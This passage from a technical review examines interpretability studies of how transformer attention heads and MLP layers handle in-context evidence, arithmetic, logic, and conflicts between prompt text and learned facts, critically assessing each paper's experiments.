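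The transformers' scores are impressive, but entropy is a more lenient measure than it looks, because it depends only on how spread out a prediction is and not on which outputs it favours. After five pairs, a model that gave 1/15 to each of fifteen outputs would score perfectly even if those included the five already revealed. Training on the right answers makes this mistake unlikely.

The MLP-only baseline is hard to interpret. If those networks process each position separately, as a transformer's MLPs do, they had no access to the earlier pairs, and the layer equations already imply that they would fail. But their error on bijections was 1.85 bits, which suggests that something else also went wrong. A network that ignored the pairs and always gave each of the 20 outputs the same probability would have an average error of about 1.1 bits, assuming that inputs never repeat, as the paper's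 description of the task says.

A revised version of the paper adds other architectures, and these weaken its original claim that attention is necessary. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, also succeeded on bijections. Mamba, a newer design that processes text without attention, tracked hidden states with about half the transformer's error. (The revision puts the transformer's own error on this task at 0.049 bits, much higher than the original figures for sequences of 20 or 50 steps.)

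### The claim that MLPs perform the update

Aggarwal and colleagues originally wrote in their abstract that the MLPs "perform the posterior update" while attention does the routing. They dropped this claim from the revised abstract, but a figure caption still attributes most of the update to the MLPs.

The evidence in that caption comes from a linear probe, a weighted sum of the stream's entries that an experimenter fits to predict some quantity. Aggarwal and colleagues fitted a probe to predict the correct entropy from the stream before each sublayer, then applied the same probe after it. The probe's error fell most across the MLPs. (The original caption is inconsistent about whether negative or positive values indicate an improvement.) The experiment measured the stream without intervening on it, so it doesn't show that the answer depends on what the MLPs added. Also, the correct entropy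 in the bijection task depends only on how many pairs have appeared in the prompt, so a probe could predict it from the token's position without any information about which outputs remain.

The study's interventions don't isolate the MLPs either. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, but each removal took out both attention and the MLP. Removing heads one at a time showed that one head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. The variant without late attention did almost as well as the full model on short sequences but very badly on long ones, which is decent evidence that late attention helps keep beliefs accurate over many steps. The study didn't include a matching variant without MLPs.

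For bijections, a single attention head could rule out the outputs already revealed. If the 20 outputs have perpendicular output vectors of length 1, the head can attend equally to the revealed outputs and write −200 times their average. With five revealed, this lowers each of their logits by 40 and leaves the other fifteen unchanged, so the softmax gives almost exactly 1/15 to each remaining output. With eighteen revealed, each of their logits falls by about 11, which is still enough to rule them out. This calculation ignores the final normalisation. The trained transformers may well have used their MLPs, but their accuracy on this task is not evidence that they needed to.

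### How small transformers count their evidence

An attention head averages its inputs, whereas Bayesian updating adds up their log-odds. This hardly matters when the number of reports is fixed, since a head that attends to sixteen reports can multiply the average by sixteen to get the sum. When the number varies, the average loses information about how many reports there were. One report of "open" and two equally reliable reports of "open" have the same average, but two should produce more confidence.

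*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) shows how one family of models weighs several pieces of evidence. The models' training sequences consist of groups of three tokens in random order. One token stands for a cause, which can be positive or negative, and the other two stand for its effects. Each effect matches the cause with probability $p$, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the group's vocabulary. When the cause comes last, the model has to infer it from the effects. For $p = 0.8$, one positive effect gives a log-odds of 1.39 that the cause is positive. Two positive effects give a log-odds of 2.77, or a probability of 0.94, and two effects that disagree give a log-odds of 0.

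They trained 45 transformers, each with two layers, one head per layer and only 4,051 parameters. For one vocabulary per model, training never scored a prediction of the cause after both effects, so the model had to extend what it had learned from the other two vocabularies. All the models learned much the same method:

1. The embeddings represent which of the three variables a token stands for and, in a separate direction, whether its value is positive or negative.
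2. Only one of the two attention layers does anything useful, and its attention pattern depends on position alone. After it, the stream is close to an average of the tokens seen so far in the group. Two effects that disagree cancel, but two that agree look much like one.
3. The final layer normalisation supplies most of the missing strength. It divides the stream by its overall size, which is smaller after two effects than after one, so the same belief comes out larger.

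The size shrinks because the vectors for the three variables add up to zero, so the average of any two equals minus half of the third. In an example with invented numbers, the variable part of the stream has length 2 after one effect and 1 after two, while the belief part, at a right angle to it, has length 0.5 both times. The total length falls from $\sqrt{4.25}$, or 2.06, to $\sqrt{1.25}$, or 1.12. Dividing by the total length makes the belief 2.06/1.12, or about 1.84, times as strong after two effects as after one, compared with the factor of 2 that Bayes' rule requires.

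The measured models also fell short in the vocabulary with the withheld cases. The stream shrank only 67% as much there as in the other vocabularies, and the models were less confident than they should have been after two effects that agreed.

Mohammadpour and Franke then tested the account by adding multiples of the belief direction to the stream just after the attention layer. The log-odds of the cause moved as predicted, by a larger amount when the model had seen two effects. After a single effect, the prediction for the other effect also moved, by close to the amount Bayes' rule prescribes. With $p = 0.8$, for example, a model that gives the cause a 0.8 probability of being positive should give the other effect a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.

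The embeddings supply the weight of each piece of evidence, and attention averages these weights. The increase from one piece to two happens mostly in the normalisation, which belongs to neither sublayer, and the MLPs are among the components that share the rest. This division of labour differs from the one Coppola describes. A model with 4,051 parameters may solve the problem in a way that a large one wouldn't, and Mohammadpour and Franke warn that the results don't transfer directly. But an experimenter who compared only attention and MLPs would have missed the role of normalisation in this model.

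### Inferring a task from demonstrations

The evidence can also be about the task itself. In the prompt "Italy: Rome. Japan: Tokyo. Peru:", the two examples indicate that the model should name the country's capital, and it has to do so for Peru.

Research on this kind of prompt has focused on function vectors, which Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues described in papers that began to appear in 2023. To find one, an experimenter averages each attention head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. The experimenter then inserts each average into the model as it processes prompts whose demonstrations pair questions with wrong answers, and measures how much more likely the model becomes to give the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages that help most. Inserting it when the prompt has no demonstrations can make the model perform the task.

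The simplest explanation of where a function vector comes from is that the model works out the task separately at each demonstration, and the heads at the end pool the results. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested this in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks, including naming capitals and putting verbs into the past tense. They cut the links between chosen positions by replacing the keys and values that one position reads from another with those from a prompt of random words, in every layer and every head. First they kept only three kinds of link:

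- from each demonstration's question to its answer ("Italy" to "Rome")
- from each answer to the last token
- from the new question ("Peru") to the last token.

This preserved at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitals and on capitalising words. Adding links from one demonstration's question to another's, and from one demonstration's answer to another's, restored at least 90% on all five tasks when the prompt had ten demonstrations. The same links worked in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of the model.

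The model interprets each demonstration partly in light of the earlier ones, mostly in the lower half of the layers, then pools information from them in the middle and upper layers. This makes sense when a demonstration is ambiguous. For example, "Luxembourg: Luxembourg" could be an example of naming capitals or of copying, but an earlier "Italy: Rome" shows that the task is naming capitals. Bakalova and colleagues found that the links between demonstrations mattered even more on prompts chosen to be ambiguous between two tasks.

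They also tested what information the links from the answers to the last token carry. Replacing it with information from other correct demonstrations of the same task did not hurt performance, but replacing it with information from mismatched pairs largely destroyed performance. These links therefore carry information about the task rather than about particular words, and most of the function-vector heads are found on them.

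Some component has to use both words to work out that Rome is the capital of Italy, just as judging whether a yellow banana is plausible requires both the colour and the fruit. MLPs are most likely to matter at this step. The experiments don't test whether they do, because they changed only what passed between positions and left all the MLPs running.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that function vectors contributed more when a model had to recall a fact, such as a country's capital or currency, than when it had to understand a supplied text, for example to judge its sentiment. They compared 17 recall datasets with 16 text-understanding datasets in six models with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, some of which had no attention or combined different designs. The heads that scored highest for recall were concentrated in a few places,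 while those for understanding a text were more scattered, and in most of the models the two groups overlapped little. Adding function vectors to prompts without demonstrations gave erratic results on the text-understanding tasks, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it made performance worse.

A possible reason is that "name the capital" is a short instruction that a single vector can hold, and the weights can then supply the answer. In a sentiment task, the model must still process a paragraph of text even after it has identified the task. Wang and colleagues also note that labels tend to match their texts less reliably in the second group of datasets, which could by itself make the heads harder to identify.

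## Answers that must be computed from the text

If MLPs do most of a transformer's computing, their contribution should be easiest to detect in arithmetic and logic tasks, where copying from the prompt is not enough.

### Greater-than and early work on arithmetic

Hanna, Liu and Variengien's *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) gave one of the first detailed accounts of how a model computes an answer from the text. They studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with two digits above 32. In the circuit they found, attention heads bring the start year to the last position, and late MLPs raise the scores of years after it.

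This matches the common account, but the task doesn't strictly need an MLP, so the circuit only shows how one trained model divides the work. There are only 100 two-digit endings, and GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 numbers at each position, which leaves room for the endings' vectors to be linearly independent. If they are, a single fixed matrix can turn each ending's vector into the sum of the output vectors for all larger endings, such as 33 to 99 for "32". A few heads could do this re-encoding with their output-value matrices.

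Arithmetic on two numbers is harder, because the answer depends on both. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan studied it with activation patching in 2023. According to a summary in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models* (Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues, 2025), they found that early MLPs process the two numbers, attention carries the result to the last token, and middle-layer MLPs at that token add information about the answer. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues looked more closely at the last-token MLPs and found a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the inputs, rather than a general algorithm for addition.

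### Whether addition needs an MLP

Whether addition requires a transformation depends on how the model encodes numbers. Suppose the stream holds the size of each number as a single entry. For 347 plus 285, two heads can then write the two numbers in the same direction, and the stream adds them. Call the total $z$, and let the final scoring step give each candidate answer $s$ the score

$$\ell(s) = sz - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s - z)^2$$

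The first form is a fixed multiple of $z$ plus a constant, so one output vector per candidate can compute it. The second form shows that the score is highest when $s = z$. With $z = 632$, the answer 632 scores 0.5 higher than 631 and 50 higher than 622. Multiplying all the scores by 20 would make even the smaller gap decisive. The residual stream would have to represent $z$ to within half a unit, but no MLP would be needed.

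It is different if the model stores a number's last digit as an angle, with 36° per unit. Then 7 is 252° and 5 is 180°, which add up to 432°, or 72° after a full turn, and 72° stands for 2. To find the new position on the circle, the model needs

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

The residual stream can add $\cos\alpha$ and $\cos\beta$ but not multiply them, so the products would have to come from an MLP or a head's attention weights. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) note in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* that language models often encode numbers in a sinusoidal form like this. That makes a transformation likely, but only an experiment can show which sublayer performs it.

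### Three-digit addition without late attention

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, looked for the point at which attention stops contributing to the answer to an addition problem. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 347+285 = ", with sums from 200 to 999. Llama-3-8B's tokeniser encodes each of these numbers as one token, so the model has to produce the whole sum in a single step. It got about 99% of the sums right.

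Yan first took pairs of prompts with different sums and copied the residual stream from one into the other, either at the last token only or at all the other tokens. The patch succeeded if the model then gave the sum from the prompt that supplied the stream:

| Stream copied after | Success, last token only | Success, all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| layers 0 to 16 | 0% | about 99% |
| layers 17 to 32 | 100% | about 0% |

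Up to layer 16, the last position holds no information about the two numbers that affects the answer, but at layer 17 it holds everything needed to produce the answer.

In the second experiment, Yan set the attention output to zero at every position, from a chosen layer up to the top, and left the MLPs running. Yan writes that accuracy hardly changes when the removal starts at layer 17 and collapses when it starts at layer 16 or earlier. But in a table in the paper, the change comes one layer higher, with accuracy near 0% when attention is removed from layer 17 upward and at least 99.9% when it is removed from layer 18 upward. The patching results fit the table better, because the information reaches the last position during layer 17 and only attention could have moved it there.

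This cumulative ablation is a much stronger test than ablating one layer at a time. If heads in layers 20 and 25 can both fetch the two numbers, they form a backup circuit, and ablating either layer alone changes nothing. Removing attention from layer 18 upward disables both, along with any other late head that might compensate. Zero ablation is also a harsh intervention, which makes the surviving accuracy more impressive. The collapse in accuracy when the ablation starts earlier is weaker evidence, because damage to the model could also cause it, but the patching results support the same conclusion.

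Yan concludes by elimination that MLPs dominate the computation after the boundary, since only MLPs, normalisation and the scoring step remain once attention is removed. Yan never ablated the MLPs. If the residual stream already contained the sum after layer 17, the later MLPs might only re-encode it for the scoring step, or might hardly matter.

Yan also edited the answer directly at the last token. Changing 423 into 453, for example, means subtracting a direction for "tens digit 2" from the stream and adding one for "tens digit 5". Each direction is the average stream for sums with that digit minus the average for sums with other digits, where all the sums have the same hundreds digit. These edits worked well when the hundreds digit matched the one used to find the directions, but mostly failed when it didn't. Rotating the directions by an amount estimated for the new hundreds digit restored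 most of the success, while random rotations did not.

Yan measured how much such directions differ between contexts, using the sum of the two ones digits as the feature and the tens digits as the context. At layer 17, the directions for the same value were still close, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 (1 would mean identical directions). By layer 28, the average had fallen to 0.41. Attention is unnecessary in almost all of these layers, so the MLPs are probably still changing how the stream encodes the numbers, though this doesn't show that they produced the sum.

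### What could happen before the boundary

Attention may compute partial results before layer 17, and an ablation that starts later can't detect this. Yan acknowledges that the experiments don't explain how earlier layers handle carries. At least three accounts fit the results:

- Heads in layer 17 bring the two numbers to the last position, and MLPs add them there.
- Heads in layer 17 bring the two numbers and add them by pooling, as in the construction above.
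- The model finishes the sum at an earlier token, such as the equals sign, and heads in layer 17 copy it to the last position.

The third possibility is a serious one because the prompt ends in a space, so the equals sign presumably comes before the last token. By layer 16, the model could have gathered both numbers at the equals sign and added them there, using attention, MLPs or both. Patching "all other tokens" also patches the equals sign, so it can't distinguish this possibility from the other two.

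The patching rules out one version of the objection, that attention builds up partial sums at the last position over many layers. If it did, overwriting the other tokens after layer 16 would have left the old partial sums in place, and the model should have mixed up the two problems. Instead, it gave the new sum about 99% of the time.

Other studies favour the first account. According to Polyakov and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues found that information from the two numbers reaches the equals sign at layers 15 and 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Yan's model. Together with the neurons they found at the last token, this suggests that the numbers arrive separately and that MLPs combine them. But a different prompt format could change where the addition happens. Copying only the equals sign's stream after layer 16 in Yan's prompts would help settle this. If the model then gave the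 new sum, the addition would already have happened at an earlier position.

### Adding one to every answer

In the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the examples imply that the answer is 7. Ye and colleagues call this off-by-one addition, and all six models they tested could do it to some extent, with accuracy rising as they added examples. They traced it in Gemma-2 9B with path patching and found a circuit of 18 attention heads in three groups:

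1. At each example's answer, previous-token heads attend back to the equals sign. Ye and colleagues suggest that the stream there already holds the ordinary sum, so these heads can record that the answer was unexpected.
2. At the final equals sign, function-induction heads attend to the earlier answers and write the instruction to add one.
3. In the last two layers, consolidation heads combine this with other information.

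The arrangement resembles an induction head, except that it carries an operation rather than a word. To test it, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six function-induction heads with those from an ordinary addition prompt. Off-by-one accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Zero and mean ablation of these heads gave the same result, while ablating six random heads had little effect.

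The heads are clearly necessary, but the circuit is incomplete. The logit of the ordinary sum minus that of the off-by-one answer was 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on off-by-one prompts. With only the circuit active, the difference was 0.56, which closes 78.4% of the gap but still slightly favours the ordinary sum.

Ye and colleagues also inserted the heads' outputs into prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. Each of the nine heads, including three weaker ones, contributed something different. For example, one promoted the digit after the expected answer, while another suppressed the expected answer. Together they favoured the digit one above the expected answer.

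The measured changes in each digit's logit depended on the expected answer. A fixed vector that went straight to the output would have changed each digit's logit by the same amount whatever the expected answer was, apart from the final rescaling. So either the heads' outputs already depended on the expected answer, or later components combined the instruction "add one" with the number. Ye and colleagues suggest that later attention and MLP layers do the addition. Their early patching experiments showed that some MLPs mattered at certain positions, but they left the MLPs to future work, so the role of the MLPs here is still a hypothesis.

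The same six heads helped with other tasks, including shifting letters along the alphabet and adding in base 8. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43 rather than 41, so a model that first finds the base-10 sum can correct it by adding 2, but only when the ones digits carry. In both kinds of problem that needed a correction, Gemma-2 9B adjusted the digits wrongly or not at all at least 83% of the time. It also changed the digits in 7% of the problems that needed no correction. Representing the instruction "add 2" seems to be easier for the model than determining when to apply it.

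### What a worked example contributes

Examples can also help with ordinary arithmetic. Polyakov and colleagues gave Pythia-12B problems with three numbers, such as "6 + 6 + 3 =", with or without a solved example like "1 + 3 + 4 = 8" before them. In their initial tests, the example raised accuracy from 28.3% to 52.1%. They kept only the problems that the model solved with the example and failed without it. They then copied the output of one MLP or attention sublayer, at one token of the example, into a run where blank padding replaced the example. They scored each copied output by how much it raised the right answer's logit relative to that of the model's original wrong answer.

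The largest effect by far came from the first layer's MLP at the example's result, the "8". It raised the logit difference by 3.16. Attention had much weaker effects, mostly in the second layer. Polyakov and colleagues then changed the example's result:

| Result in the example | Effect of the first MLP | Accuracy with the changed example |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged ("8") | 3.16 | 100% |
| wrong number ("15") | 2.53 | 37.4% |
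| right number in the other format ("eight") | 1.53 | 30.6% |
| wrong number in the other format ("fifteen") | 1.38 | 29.2% |
| random word or letter ("beta") | 0.71 | 0% |

They conclude that a consistent format matters more than a correct example, but the accuracy figures support this only weakly. The selection guarantees 100% accuracy with the original example, so almost any change to it could lower accuracy. A wrong number also lowered accuracy nearly as much as a different format did.

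The large MLP effect also doesn't show that the MLP does any arithmetic. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP receives only the embedding of its own token. At "8", it has no access to "1 + 3 + 4", and the patched run doesn't contain those numbers anywhere. A correct 8 and an incorrect 8 would therefore produce exactly the same patch, which gives the rest of the model information about which number was at that position. The drop from 3.16 to 2.53 must come from which numbers appeared there, not from whether they were right.

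When Polyakov and colleagues patched this MLP together with the attention sublayer of one later layer, the effects of attention grew, especially in layers 4 to 6 at the example's result, as we would expect if later heads carry what the first MLP wrote. Adding a function vector raised Pythia-12B's accuracy on numerals as much as an example did, which also suggests that the example mainly conveys the kind of answer required. These results don't show how the model adds 6, 6 and 3. Partial sums can be decoded from the stream, but the model may not use them.

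### Logic problems

Some logical operations need no more than pooling. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let $o$ be 1 if the operator is "or" and 0 if it is "and". The combined statement is true exactly when

$$a + b + o > 1.5$$

so a weighted sum is enough, even if the operator varies between prompts. Negation is different. "Not" reverses a truth value, which is the same problem as "not closed" in the sixteen reports, and it requires a transformation.

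*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on prompts whose answers must be computed from the text. A typical prompt is "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not" and the answer is True. The prompts cover 11 rules of logic, and some require an intermediate result.

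They divided each prompt into its facts, its expression and its question. One layer at a time, they replaced the MLP outputs for all the tokens in one part with the average MLP output over the whole prompt. They repeated this with the attention outputs, and with both together. This is one of the few studies that test both sublayers the same way.

Attention and MLPs had similar profiles across layers. With either sublayer ablated, the facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. The order was the same in all four models, and also when the expression came before the facts. Attention mattered somewhat more than MLPs for the expression in middle layers and for the question in later ones, which fits a role in carrying information, but the difference was modest. The two might matter at different depths if attention only carried the truth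 values and MLPs only evaluated the expression, but these profiles don't separate the two roles.

That need not mean the sublayers do the same job. If, as in the chain circuit, a head brings a truth value to the expression and an MLP in the same layer or the next one evaluates it, ablating either will lose the answer at about the same depth. Comparing prompts with and without negation would reveal more, since only negation forces some component to transform the truth value. Chen, Yan and colleagues separate their profiles by the number of reasoning steps but not by rule.

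The replacement value may also hide some of the effect, because it is an average over the whole prompt, including the ablated part. If the only fact is "A is True", the average still contains a trace of "True".

The evidence about attention is more specific than the evidence about MLPs. When the expression came before the facts, patching the residual stream at a fact's truth value had less and less effect through the middle layers, while patching it at the fact's variable name had more. Chen, Yan and colleagues interpret this as attention heads copying the truth value to the variable. They also identified heads that attend from the expression or question back to the truth values. In the Qwen3 models, ablating these heads did far more damage than ablating heads with no assigned role. In Mistral, both ablations did severe damage. In Llama, removing eight heads from any of the three groups they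 identified reduced accuracy to about the same level. They didn't break down the MLPs this way, and they acknowledge that their results show when MLPs matter but not what the MLPs compute.

The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference between models. Chen, Yan and colleagues analysed only prompts that a model answered correctly both in the original version and in a version with the opposite answer. When the facts came first, the Qwen3 models did this on about 76% of prompts, Llama on 38.4% and Mistral on 35.1%. A model that guessed independently would get both versions right 25% of the time. Many of the correct answers analysed for Llama and Mistral may therefore be lucky guesses, with no successful reasoning for an ablation to disrupt.

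## When the text and learned associations disagree

In the Eiffel Tower example, the text supports "Rome" and training supports "Paris". According to a second common account, attention supplies information from the prompt, MLPs supply what the model learned in training, and the two compete to determine the answer.

The layer equations imply that this account can be literally true only of associations with the last word. The MLP at the prompt's final "in" can promote "the", because "in the" is a common pair of words, but it can't promote "Paris" unless an attention head has brought it information about the Eiffel Tower. The best evidence for the account also concerns associations with the last word.

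### A recall task with a noisy answer

Chen and colleagues, whose Madrid example appeared earlier, built a small task in which the text and learned associations conflict. Each sequence contains 256 tokens, mostly drawn from 65 ordinary characters, one of which is the trigger. For each sequence, a program picks one character at random as the correct output. The token after each trigger is the correct output half the time and otherwise a noise token that is the same in all sequences. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict what follows.

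If the trigger is "q", the correct output is "m" and the noise token is "#", a sequence might contain "q m", "q #" and "q m" again, then end with "q". The model can learn only from this sequence that "m" is correct. But "#" often follows "q" in every sequence, so the weights can store that association.

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on this task. It gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, which is right for its training data. When they removed the second layer's MLP, the probability of the correct output rose to about 0.98, so in this model that MLP supplies the learned association. Attention supplies the answer from the context, with the second attention layer attending to the correct outputs that followed earlier triggers and skipping the noise tokens.

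### Why the MLP learns the noise first

To explain this division, Chen and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear MLP side by side. All its weights start at zero, so every token is equally likely at first. The first training step raises each token's score in proportion to how often it was the right answer and how much the training input resembles the current one.

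Every sequence ends with the trigger, so the MLP receives nearly the same input each time. The noise token follows that input with probability $\alpha$, and each of the $N$ ordinary characters with probability $(1-\alpha)/N$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the noise token's lead after one step is therefore about

$$\eta\left(\alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{N}\right)$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $N = 65$, this is $0.49\eta$.

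Attention starts with equal weights on all positions, so its input is an average over the whole sequence. The averages for two sequences depend little on the trigger, and they overlap little when there are many characters. Chen and colleagues prove that the lead from attention is only about $\eta\alpha/N$, or $0.008\eta$ here. Attention needs a number of training sequences proportional to $N$ to distinguish this signal from chance variation, while the number the MLP needs grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

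Once the MLP predicts the noise token, attending to more copies of it does little to improve the predictions. Chen and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the next training step for the attention scores favours positions just after a trigger and, among those, positions holding the correct output over positions holding the noise token.

These proofs cover single steps near the start of training in a simplified model. Attention could also learn the noise with a larger learning rate and enough data, so the division in these proofs reflects learning speed rather than ability. The trained two-layer model followed the predicted order, learning the noise very early and the correct output later. Pythia-1B also consistently predicted "the" on the name task early in training, and began to prefer the right name only after about 2,000 steps.

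### Removing "the" and revealing "Spain"

For their tests on larger models, Chen and colleagues used LASER, a method that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

LASER keeps the largest pieces of a matrix and drops the rest. Sharma and colleagues searched for the best settings for each model and dataset, and often got the best results by keeping less than a fifth of the pieces of an MLP matrix in a fairly late layer.

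Truncating MLP weights in Pythia-1B changed its predictions after "Madrid is located in" as follows:

| Next word | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

The logit difference between "Spain" and "the" rose from −1.8 to 2.4. On the name task, the probability of the right name rose from 2.3 to 12.3 times that of "the".

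The Madrid prompt never mentions Spain, though, so both "Spain" and "the" come from the weights, and the result doesn't show a conflict between the prompt and training. Chen and colleagues classify "Spain" as in-context reasoning because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in", whereas "the" depends only on the last word. This distinction is reasonable, but it differs from the one in the common account. If late MLPs supplied everything the model had learned, truncating them should have weakened "Spain" as well.

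"The" isn't a mistake here either. The full model continued with "the north of Spain", which names the right country but the wrong region. When the prompt ended in "located in the country of", the full model predicted "Spain" directly. Truncation may therefore change how the model phrases an answer more than whether it can produce one.

Truncation can also lower accuracy, so the discarded weights evidently do more than promote generic words. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, truncation raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With four or eight examples, it lowered the accuracy of all three tested models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 56.0% to 53.8% with eight examples.

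### Early studies of conflicting facts

In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick studied prompts that contradict what a model has learned about capital cities. According to a summary in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Yu and colleagues used logit attribution to find heads in Pythia-1.4B that favoured either the learned, factual answer or the one in the prompt, then multiplied those heads by a constant. Weakening a head that favoured the factual answer made factual answers much rarer. Strengthening such heads had a smaller effect, and factual answers never exceeded 20%.

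In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of facts. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They kept only facts that GPT-2 small completed correctly without the false statement. When the false statement was included, the model preferred the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

Some of their results fit the common account. At the subject "iPhone" in the second sentence, the first MLP raised the average logit of the true answer from 0.90 to 1.93. They measured this by applying the final scoring step to an early stream, which they acknowledge can mislead in early layers. At the last position, the attention sublayers contributed more than the MLPs to the false answer's lead.

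Unexpectedly, the heads that helped the true answer, "Apple", attended to "Google", just as the copying heads did, and lowered its score more than they raised the score of "Apple". Much of the competition at the last position was therefore between attention heads that copied the word in the text and others that suppressed it.

Ortu and colleagues raised the share of true answers to about 50% in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B by multiplying a few attention weights after the softmax. Suppose a head gives "Google" a weight of 0.3 and lowers its logit by 0.6. Multiplying the weight by 5 makes it 1.5, which is above the softmax's maximum of 1, and the head now lowers the logit by 3.

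### Heads that suppress copying in general

Ortu and colleagues called the heads that favour the truth "factual recall heads". McDougall and colleagues had studied one of them and described its role as copy suppression. Campregher and colleagues set out to reconcile these findings. They first repeated the GPT-2 experiment, scaling up the attention that two of its heads paid to the false word:

| Multiplier on the attention weight | True answers out of 10,000 |
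|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 412 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

At a multiplier of 100, the model mostly produced other words. Scaling random heads in the same layers by up to 10 rarely changed the answer.

These heads suppress the repetition of an earlier word whether or not it is correct, so they are not detecting falsehoods. Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing the false word in the prompt with the true one, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". When they strengthened the heads with a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, and so did Pythia-6.9B, which mostly produced "the" or "also" instead.

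They also noticed that in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Apple Watch" contains "Apple". With a multiplier of 10, the model gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others, where it gave neither candidate answer 45% of the time. Much of the apparent recall was probably copying from the subject's name. In Pythia-6.9B the gap was smaller, and when the name didn't contain the answer, scaling raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

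The number of true answers also depended on the form of the two sentences, ranging from 10 to 2,186 out of 10,000 with GPT-2's attention unchanged. For each form of the first sentence, the model gave the fewest true answers when the second sentence had the same form. An induction head would produce this pattern, since it finds the word to copy by matching the text that came before that word.

### Learned associations inside attention heads

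A head's weights also come from training, so they too can store associations. Campregher and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to $W_O W_V$ for several heads in Pythia-6.9B and listed the words closest to each direction. For the head that most favoured true answers, these words were mainly places and languages. Another head favoured the text's answer for places and the true answer for languages. Its average effect was close to zero, so its role would not show up in averages alone.

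These word lists show which topics a head deals with, but they don't show that the head stores a fact such as the official language of Australia. A head can suppress "Indonesian" without storing the fact that the right answer is English.

There is more direct evidence that heads carry learned answers. Kahardipraja and colleagues' parametric heads carry facts about people, although earlier MLPs may supply those facts. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) also cites a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues that identified separate heads for retrieving information from the prompt and from memory. Removing some of these heads could shift a model's preference between the two sources.

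Chen and colleagues also studied their noisy task in a model without MLPs. The attention value matrix then had to store the association between the trigger and the noise token, which it did in a rank-one component with a small singular value. In a simplified version with two ordinary tokens, they proved that the full matrix eventually predicts noise at the rate seen in training. Keeping only the largest component makes the probability of the correct answer approach 1 as training continues. An attention layer can therefore hold both kinds of information, and the same truncation method can separate them.

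### Copying heads and knowledge in retrieved answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model may still hallucinate, meaning that it makes a claim the documents don't support. *ReDeEP* (2024) traces these hallucinations to "copying heads", which should bring in the retrieved text, and "knowledge FFNs" (FFN is another name for MLP), which add learned knowledge to the stream.

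The researchers found that when the model knew the truth, the copying heads used the retrieved text more accurately and the knowledge MLPs added less to the stream than when it hallucinated. The smaller MLP contribution is surprising if the retrieved text and the model's learned knowledge simply compete, because one would then expect the MLPs to contribute most when the model has the right knowledge.

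They use this pattern to propose a hallucination detector and a method called AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), which strengthens the copying heads and weakens the knowledge MLPs. The comparison alone doesn't show which component caused the errors. If the heads fail to bring in the right passage, the MLPs after them receive different inputs, which may make them add more. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change what attention reads while holding the MLP outputs fixed.

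### Attention that changes what the MLPs contribute

Paraselli and colleagues ran such an experiment on vision-language models, which accept both text and images. They gave a model a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then asked about it, either by name or with a picture. They used only cases in which the model recognised the subject and knew the true answer. The table shows how often some of the models gave the answer they had learned rather than the one in the text:

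| Model and question | Subject named in text | Subject shown in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, country of a building | 2.2% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, artist of an artwork | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, country of a building | 88.8% | 98.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B, country of a building | 3.6% | 2.9% |

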